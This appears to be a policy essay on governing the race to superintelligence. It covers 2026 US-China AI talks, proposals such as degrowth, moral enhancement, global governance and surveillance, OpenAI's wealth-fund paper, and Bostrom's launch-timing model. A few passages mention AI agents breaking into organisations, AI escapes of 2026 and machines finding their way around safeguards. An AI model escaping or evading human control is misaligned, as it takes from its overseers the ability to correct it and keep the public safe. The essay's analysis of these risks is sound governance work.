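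*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents.

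A US-China incident channel could be valuable after a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations, because a prompt warning might stop a government from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. But the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Officials also had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel depends on a government choosing to report its own failures, so it does not amount to verification.

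The United States and China both had plans for the November talks. Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators and listed a shared definition of serious risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a say for more countries. Any treaty would need the first two, since a government can't report or punish something it has not defined.

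The United States and China disagree about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States and nine other countries then reportedly signed a declaration on AI. On 16 November, after the reported signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The same day, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

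Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI.

The most specific result concerns war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. If China accepts Bessent's description, the new understanding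 would go much further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It would be very hard to verify, because a rival cannot see from outside whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or approved it in two seconds, and a software update could remove the officer from the decision altogether. The understanding might still make an accidental war less likely, but it does not limit how capable either country's AI may become.

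It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By the end of November, there was no public sign of a separate session or of any results from one. The exchange may have been postponed, or the governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

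So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they have not limited AI development. The September talks did not cover chips, which inspectors would have to count. American policy may also be making chips harder to count. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building up its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The more chips China makes for itself, the less American sales records can show about how many it has.

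The two countries could still take a modest first step. In Caixin, Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common tests would give officials practice in defining dangers together and, like the first limits on CFCs, would give governments something to tighten later. They would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

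## Proposals to change societies before building superintelligence

A treaty would restrain the United States and China without making either less eager to beat the other. Some writers think this would make the treaty too fragile. They would change what makes people, companies and states compete, but they disagree about whether to start with the economy, human nature or global governance.

### An economy that no longer rewards growth

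Suppose engineers have solved alignment, and every AI system does what its owner's business requires. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that this could still end badly for nearly everyone, including the owners. He blames competition between companies, which works like natural selection. The companies that grow fastest crowd out the rest, whatever anyone intended. To grow, a company needs earnings that it can keep and reinvest. For all companies together, Pueyo writes these retained earnings as

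RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g,

where F is what companies produce, w is the wage for labour L, i is the return that owners receive on capital K, δ is the rate at which that capital wears out, and g is net taxes.

Everything after F leaves less to reinvest, so selection works against it. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earns 10% a year on its capital. The first pays half of its earnings to shareholders, while the second reinvests everything. After 30 years, the second is about four times as large as the first. Pueyo imagines an economy in which AI has removed most technical limits and governments do little except serve markets. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Companies without owners outgrow those that pay dividends, and software replaces executives. Eventually, companies might produce mainly for one another and grow without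 benefiting anybody.

Pueyo's argument, if right, weakens Bostrom and colleagues' claim that even a small share of a much richer world economy would make everyone well off. Most of the growth might come from online services while food and energy stayed scarce. The price of essentials would then rise, and a small share of the new wealth might not buy enough to live on.

Pueyo proposes degrowth, a programme for smaller economies that share more and use less energy and material. He wants to encourage altruism, collective responsibility and contentment with having enough. One tool is a "common good balance sheet", which scores companies on their social and environmental record so that customers and governments can favour the better ones. It could also rate how dangerous a company's software is. Social movements would begin the work, and some members of the elite would join once they saw that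 AI could replace them too. Weaker competition would slow innovation, and if people kept building dangerous AI, someone they knew would be more likely to notice and interfere. Pueyo gives no timetable, but says the change must come before a point of no return, which could arrive well before superintelligence as societies come to depend on automated markets.

Pueyo's argument relies heavily on governments not intervening. He expects them to lose control as they compete for business, but governments in rich countries still collect about a third of national income in tax, which is hard to reconcile with competition wearing taxes down. He also compares people who live off companies cleverer than themselves to parasites, which in nature survive mainly by breeding fast. Unlike parasites, however, people write laws and command the police, at least until AI systems take over those jobs too. The leading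 AI companies have also grown largely on investors' money rather than retained earnings, so people who want a return still have some influence over them. Pueyo has a better case for the more modest claim that aligning each company's AI would not determine what the economy as a whole does.

### Changing human nature

For most of history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could hurt only those nearby. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that our moral instincts still suit that life, because our sense of justice extends mainly to our own group. Technology has given a few governments the means to destroy the world, and may soon give many more people the same power. Doing harm is also easier than doing good. A driver could kill several people on any day, but most drivers never get a chance to save as many. Anyone trying to protect life from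 plots to end it would have to foil every plot, since a single success would be enough to end all life.

In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue that scientists should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means of moral enhancement. These would work alongside ordinary education to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In an earlier paper, they wrote that there were strong reasons to make safe moral enhancement obligatory, so governments might eventually require the treatments. If the treatments worked, fewer people would be willing to risk everyone's lives. In a race to superintelligence, treating the few hundred people who run the leading AI companies and governments would matter most.

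The best-known objection comes from the bioethicist John Harris in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand "though free to fall". Harris writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must", so he thinks a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue along with freedom.

Persson and Savulescu reply that if causes fully settle our choices, a treatment only makes us choose well more often, and we are as free as before. If causes do not fully settle our choices, no treatment can settle them either, and we can still do wrong. They add that a decent person who could never bring herself to murder is no less free than a murderer. That seems right, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that Harris is inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters.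 But this is a defence of being kinder, not of forcing people to become kinder. A government with the power to treat its citizens' characters could also make them obedient and present this as moral improvement.

Harris also thinks we already have methods that work, since education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism in a hundred years without any drugs. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and that hatred can return quickly, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

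The evidence that biomedical treatments could do better is thin. The most famous candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. In 2005, researchers reported that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) report in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that six studies had failed to repeat the result by 2015, and that a large preregistered replication in 2020 found that the general claim no longer held. They examined the most cited papers on oxytocin and social behaviour and judged the evidence weak.

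*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a more encouraging result from a trial with 180 adults. Oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made people less willing to endorse harming some to benefit others. However, the participants were judging imagined situations, and philosophers disagree about whether such reluctance is an improvement. Electrical or magnetic brain stimulation looks no more promising. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it would probably change some moral decisions but not others.

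Savulescu has since helped to plan a review of the arguments about psychedelic drugs. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, report that some authors now think trying to fine-tune single traits such as empathy is a dead end. Psychedelics might instead loosen fixed habits of thought, though they can also make people more suggestible. The planned review concentrates on people who choose to take the drugs. Voluntary use avoids Harris's worry about freedom but loses most of the protection, because someone who would risk everyone's lives to be first to superintelligence is unlikely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2011 that finding and applying such techniques would take time, "quite possibly too much time".

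### Waiting while the world learns to govern itself

In *Planet in Peril*, Bess (2022) studies four dangers (fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and AI) and finds that efforts to control all four fail because of relations between states. Each country fears that if it holds back, another will go ahead and gain power over it.

Bess wants governments to build a federal system of global governance in stages, maturing around 2150. They would make the UN Security Council reflect the real distribution of power, give countries weighted votes, reduce the gap between rich and poor, and create a collective force able to deal with countries that cheat. National governments would still do most governing, and the UN would coordinate only global matters such as military security, climate and dangerous technologies. Countries would then have less reason to race, because their safety would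 no longer depend on being stronger than their neighbours.

In an online appendix, *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess also argues for waiting until we are "completely certain" that such AI would do no harm. He imagines a robot that keeps redesigning itself until its makers no longer recognise it. He argues that a machine with a will of its own would find its way around any safeguard, while one without a will would be controllable but much less useful. The choice between control and usefulness is less stark than he suggests, because developers can still shut down agents that work unsupervised for hours, though the escapes of 2026 show that control can fail. No technology meets the standard of complete certainty, so in practice his proposal would be a permanent ban.

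The obvious objection to the global plan is that it is too slow. In 2022, Bess expected general-purpose machines with a broad range of human abilities in three to five decades, roughly 80 to 100 years before his system of governance would be mature. That gap now looks longer. He replies that cooperation makes people safer at every stage of building the system, and that interim measures such as AI safety research can give governments more time.

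He also denies that people must build whatever they can. Airlines flew the supersonic Concorde in the 1970s but found it far too expensive, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. This is a fair answer to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. But Concorde disappeared because it was unprofitable, whereas investors are spending vast sums on AI because they expect a profit.

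### Policing a vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that civilisation may have survived its own inventions mainly by luck, since it might have turned out that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. None has been drawn so far. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably solve the most serious disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, the wish to destroy. Bostrom leaves open whether the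 hypothesis is true, but argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user to cause a catastrophe or many thousands. If the number needed could lie anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would remove only 5 to 10% of the danger. This is a serious problem for moral enhancement as a defence against terrorists, but less serious in a race between two or three states, where a change in a few governments would matter a great deal. Bostrom points out that a technology that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

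Protecting against most black balls would therefore require much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would run the policing, and an international institution or a single dominant superpower would make sure that every state took part.

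The proposal's two parts, surveillance and global governance, address different problems. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence in which the leader must either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to a more reckless rival. Global governance could solve this problem by regulating the race, but making citizens wear cameras around their necks would not. Bostrom concedes that stronger control at home may even make conflict between states worse. Surveillance would become relevant later, if algorithms improved so much that a small group could build a dangerous system on a few chips, as the MIRI treaty draft anticipates.

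Both halves of the system Bostrom describes could lead to tyranny, as he acknowledges. A despot could use it to crush rebellion, and a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that surveillance, persuasive AI and autonomous weapons could together let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign yet of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. "Uncritical" is a little unfair, since Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether such a system would be desirable overall.

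He suggests building the system but leaving most of it switched off, because it would take years to build and a new danger might give only hours or days of warning. To prevent abuse, several independent bodies would have to consent before anyone could use it, and officials would see only what they needed. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse version from being built in a panic. That is possible, but the safeguards would depend on the people able to change the software. If a leader had a loyal AI workforce, as Davidson and colleagues fear, the hardest part of a coup would already be done. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism among its open research questions.

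Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes a gentler approach, a map of possible technologies that would show in advance which ones are dangerous so that people could avoid them. This might help with an unexpected danger from biology. It would help less with superintelligence, because many of the people building it already say that it is dangerous.

### How long such changes have taken

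Large moral and political changes do happen, and some have been quick:

| Change | Start | First major result | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Atlantic slave trade | British campaigners organised in 1787 | Britain banned its own trade in 1807 | The last slave ships crossed in the 1860s |
| Not using nuclear weapons | The United States bombed two Japanese cities in 1945 | By 1953, American officials saw a taboo as an obstacle | No state has used one in war for 81 years |
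| Not cloning people | Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997 | 19 European countries signed a ban in January 1998 | The UN adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 |

Ending the slave trade took about 80 years, and slave ships carried roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic after Britain's ban. Besides using persuasion, Britain had the Royal Navy seize ships and pressed other countries into treaties, in Brazil's case by sending warships into its harbours. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) puts the cost to Britain at nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. The slave trade is the closest match to superintelligence in that powerful people were making a great deal of money from what the campaigners wanted to stop.

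The nuclear taboo formed faster, but it covers only the use of nuclear weapons. While it held, the superpowers built up some 70,000 warheads, and nine states now have them. A taboo on use would do little against superintelligence if people could lose control of a system while developing or testing it. Governments have not disarmed despite several decades of fear, which is why Bostrom doubts that they will act in time once a new danger becomes obvious.

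Countries took less than a year to produce a treaty against human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But this restraint required little sacrifice, because cloning a human would be dangerous for the child, few people wanted to do it, and a country that refused lost nothing. Even so, the United States never passed a federal ban, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite widespread opposition to such experiments. He was jailed afterwards, but punishing someone after they had built a system able to take over the world would be too late.

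Bess and Harris's preferred examples are of slow change. Western Europe took about four decades to go from wartime ruin to the Maastricht Treaty. Women's legal equality, which seemed utopian in 1850, took more than a century in many countries. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is 15 months away. Among these cases, only the restraint on cloning came fast enough to fit that schedule, and it required the least of people.

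A shock can speed up reform. The League of Nations began work 14 months after the First World War ended, and the United Nations within weeks of the end of the Second. Bess expects future disasters to drive reform too. But both organisations came after tens of millions of deaths, and people cannot rely on learning from a first disaster with superintelligence.

### Where the cooperation would come from

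Rivals race because they do not trust each other enough to stop, and most of these proposals cannot begin without that trust. Pueyo says a key step is bringing world markets under democratic control, which no country could do alone. Bess's proposal requires the great powers to give up some of their advantage in the Security Council, and each of the five permanent members can veto any change to the UN Charter. A government considering compulsory moral enhancement would want to know that its rival's generals were also being treated.

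However, cooperation can start small. Bess's best example, European unity, began in 1951 when six countries agreed to pool their coal and steel. They trusted each other very little at first, but an American army protected them and Germany had been defeated and occupied, so the risk of cooperating was low. Britain began its campaign against the slave trade alone, and could wait decades for other countries to join because its navy dominated the seas.

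The United States could also start alone, by limiting its own AI companies. MIRI estimates that it would then have about six months to persuade China to join before a Chinese company caught up. Joint steps that require little sacrifice, such as common safety tests, are a more promising start, but nobody knows whether they would lead to larger ones before someone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom hypothesizes that one superpower could become dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else, which would make trust unnecessary. But states race because they want that dominance, so a government that took this route would hasten the danger it was trying to end.

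### If only some societies change

Countries that reform before others may suffer for it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses alone gives up more than half of its chance of a safe win and makes catastrophe only slightly less likely. Pueyo's theory predicts the same problem. If faster-growing companies crowd out slower ones, faster-growing countries may also crowd out a country that chooses degrowth. That country would also have less money for chips and defence. For this reason, Pueyo wants to change the rules of the world economy as well as people's values.

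Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries. Distance protected Japan until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Distance would not protect a country that renounced superintelligence from a rival whose AI could attack its computers from anywhere.

How much a partial change achieves depends on who makes it. If a hundred countries without AI companies renounced superintelligence, the race would go on almost as before. The Netherlands alone could do more, because makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few thousand researchers could also do more by refusing to work on the most dangerous projects, at least while companies still need them. Reformers who want to reduce the danger soon would do better to focus on these people and places than to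 try to improve everyone's values.

### Who decides that people are ready

Anyone who says humanity must mature before building superintelligence needs a way to tell when it has. Persson and Savulescu consider people more moral if they are more altruistic and have a stronger sense of justice. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what it is to act morally. He says that, by the same reasoning, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral. Pueyo counts being content with enough as progress, but many people in poor countries, who have never had enough, would see economic growth as the more urgent moral aim.

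People also tend to overlook the faults of their own time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* observes that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time did not see as problems. A committee assessing human maturity in 1960 might have missed those defects and judged its own society mature, and a committee today could easily make the same mistake.

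Rulers have used claims of immaturity to justify their power before. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under Britain, France and other powers on the grounds that their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". The governing powers had a large say in when those peoples would be considered ready, and they benefited from staying. Iraq became independent in 1932, but Namibia, which the League placed under South Africa, did not until 1990. People who judge whether the world is ready for superintelligence could be tempted in either direction. An AI company would gain if they declared it ready, while a government with the only licence for advanced research would gain every year they said it was not.

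## The case for preparing while AI advances

Most proposals to change societies first would take decades, and superintelligence may arrive much sooner. A rival view is that societies should prepare during the transition to superintelligence rather than before it. One argument is that better AI can help people govern AI, so a society that halted development early would lose some of the best tools for becoming ready. Another is that while societies wait, people will keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure.

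### What can wait for superintelligence

In its extreme form, the view is that only alignment needs work today. If alignment fails, AI takes over and all other preparations are useless. If it succeeds, people can ask superintelligence to solve their remaining problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. They see little sense in spending heavily on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, because they expect the technology to arrive late.

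Other problems will come before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to help with them, or need work that people must start early:

| Problem | Why it cannot wait | What people could do now |
|---|---|---|
| A leader uses AI to seize power | It may take much less than superintelligence, and the winner would control whatever AI came next | Settle which orders AI systems must refuse |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | Governments are making them now, and the last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years | Agree on limits that will still make sense if technology speeds up |
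| Reckless or incompetent leaders | Politicians and chief executives usually stay for years, and replacing them takes months or longer | Support more responsible candidates and companies |
| Sharing power between rivals | Nobody has a reason to share after winning | Make a binding agreement while the winner is unknown |
| Officials who cannot use good AI advice | Security rules and training take time to change | Buy secure systems and train staff |

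MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how far decisions might lag behind events by imagining the past century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Superintelligent advisers might have helped him, but he would still have had to read their advice, decide whether to trust it and persuade his generals.

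The power-sharing deal has the clearest deadline. A country with a 20% chance of winning the race should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because even a fifth of so much wealth would meet almost any need. As with Tan's windfall clause, it is hard to make the promise binding on whoever wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help. For example, two countries might build a treaty's limits into their automated armies and let each other check them. Countries can't do this yet, so the deal may have to come before the technology that would make it credible.

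They would also like a slower intelligence explosion. A country with a large lead could slow down when progress was fastest, and mandatory safety tests would delay releases. Their most surprising suggestion is to start the explosion sooner. If developers found better algorithms now, fewer easy improvements would remain for automated researchers to find later, and progress might be spread over more years. A moratorium would leave more of those improvements for later, which might make the explosion faster. But starting sooner leaves less time before the first dangerous systems and more time afterwards, which is a bad trade if the first one escapes control.

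MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Both sides of the argument about preconditions could use such a sign, because "in time" means little without one. If it appeared before the power-sharing deal was reached, supporters of the strict view would stop development, while MacAskill and Moorhouse would keep working on the remaining problems.

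### Tools that make a society more competent

The forum post *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* gives AI a larger part in preparing society. It argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, they will probably do so because they failed to coordinate, steer their institutions or understand what was happening. A society above some level of competence could avoid nearly all such disasters and then put off solving alignment for as long as it needed. The post proposes using AI to reach that level, perhaps as a higher priority than technical work on alignment. Society would still have to be ready first, but AI would do much of the work of preparing it.

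Forecasting is the most advanced of the tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted developers to build AI forecasters better than any person, and AI systems have since become roughly as good as the best human forecasters. A government with reliable forecasts would be less likely to mistake a rival's ordinary research for a final push to build superintelligence.

AI could help governments negotiate without revealing secrets to each other. Two governments might both gain from a limit on chips, but neither wants to disclose how many it has. Each could tell an AI delegate the true number. The delegates would work out a deal, report only its terms and erase everything else. Both governments would have to believe that the delegates had erased the information and that neither delegate secretly favoured the country that built it.

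AI could also help citizens and legislatures monitor those in power. In Taiwan, the consultation platform vTaiwan used a program called Pol.is to group people by opinion and find statements that won support across the groups. Weyl, Evans and White describe in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* how the government made such methods routine. They also want permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and publicly available legal models that would let ordinary people challenge those decisions quickly and cheaply.

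Some evidence suggests that tools of this kind work. Weyl and colleagues report that Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to misleading posts, roughly halves how often people reshare them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. These gains are useful but fall far short of what a society would need to govern superintelligence. The experiment also shows that an AI can change people's minds, and its owner could use that power for purposes other than correcting false beliefs.

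The people with the most to gain and the fewest rules to follow will probably adopt new tools first. Advertisers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital persuasion. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse found in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. Weyl and colleagues expect AI to help the executive more than courts or legislatures, because the executive runs the surveillance, investigations and enforcement that AI makes cheaper.

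Many AI tools for building trust are also harder to adopt than tools for gaining an edge, because they need at least two willing users instead of one. A general can use a forecasting system to plan an attack without anyone else's permission, but an AI delegate that negotiates is useless until the other side accepts one too. If governments leave adoption to chance, AI will probably strengthen competition before it helps rivals exercise restraint.

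The post's author replied to such doubts in the comments, arguing that some of the most important uses, such as international coordination and oversight of AI laboratories, require few users, so a small number of well-equipped officials could make a large difference. The author added that many leaders of AI laboratories worry about extinction, which gives them a stronger motive to cooperate than leaders of social media companies had. Another commenter was less hopeful, writing that in 1980 he would have expected the internet to do more for good decisions than he now expects of language models, yet it made coordination both better and worse. A third feared that AI could produce several peaceful, well-informed factions that were bitterly hostile to each other.

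Access to the best tools can also disappear. In mid-2026, according to Weyl and colleagues, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled both models for every customer. A foreign ministry that relied on those models for forecasts or treaty work would have lost them at once. Governments that want AI to help them cooperate will need systems that no single rival can switch off.

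### A company's plan for absorbing superintelligence

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, introduces a 13-page paper of proposals for how to prepare. The company called the proposals early and exploratory, and Sam Altman compared them to the New Deal, the United States' reforms in response to the Great Depression.

OpenAI's central proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*, the paper also proposes levies on companies that save heavily by replacing workers with machines. This would protect government revenue, much of which now comes from taxes on wages. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes safety nets that would start automatically,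 a four-day week and "containment playbooks" for AI that escapes control. The Decoder reports that the paper names OpenAI itself as a company in which the gains might concentrate.

The paper does not say how to pay for the fund. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes Altman's earlier idea of having large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. A fund that kept all its shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27.

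By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and opened a workshop in Washington. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks on public ownership of part of the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5%, which would be donated to start the wealth fund. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $150 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $6 annually. The payments would become significant only if the company grew enormously, as its leaders expect.

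Congress has a much larger proposal before it, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity at once. Senator Bernie Sanders released the bill's text in June, and its wealth fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

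Such ownership could help a government halt a dangerous training run in time, which no public authority has yet shown it can do. A government with half the votes and seats on the board could learn about the danger early and press for a halt from inside. But the same government would be paying its voters out of AI profits, so a halt would cost them money. Even a 5% stake would give a government a conflict of interest when it regulated the company. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this problem. And a fund that pays only Americans would not make China less afraid of losing the race.

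The most serious charge against OpenAI's paper is that it substitutes for regulation. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks changes this large will not happen without a hard political fight. He writes that if OpenAI stays out of that fight, the paper is public relations that provides "cover for regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint in his title, *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*.

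The paper itself does not support the charge, because it endorses regulation to protect children and reduce national security risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. OpenAI's political activity is harder to defend. The company's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin has also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine a similar law in California. Leicht suggests that the industry spend its lobbying money on promoting the new agenda instead, which would make the charge much weaker.

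Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard most of the ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024, but that a way to carry them out was missing. Weyl and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole field, where they find detailed plans for building superintelligence but "little more than a gesture" towards the institutions that would have to absorb it. They say that even Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy lists areas that need "reimagining" without working out what that would involve. They call the neglected task "reverse alignment", which means changing institutions, skills and laws so that society can use AI safely.

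Weyl and colleagues' own essay is more specific about methods. For instance, people could prove they are real without revealing who they are by using a cryptographic credential or having two trusted members of a network vouch for them. But the essay covers twelve areas, from privacy to education, and gives none of them a budget or deadline. The history it cites is also less encouraging than Weyl and colleagues suggest. They say that adapting to industry, electricity and the internet took decades of deliberate investment. India built a national identity system faster and brought hundreds of millions of people into banking, but some of the poorest were denied food rations and pensions when identity checks failed. If adapting to AI also takes decades, preparing during the transition will work only if the transition is slow.

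### What waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for the people in it.

He counts only people now alive and asks what would give them the longest lives. On average they have about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it at once lengthens the average life when

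(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on averaging. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, but the other three lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would also rise, to 42 years. Hardly anyone would approve of such a launch. Bostrom says the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and he later adds factors it leaves out.

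The most important addition is time. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at p and safety work steadily reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk shrinks. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Before that point, a year of safety work saves more expected life than the year's deaths cost. Afterwards it saves less. The formula gives these waiting times:

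| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a 10% yearly fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. They are often short when safety improves very slowly too, because waiting achieves little. In the second column, people would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

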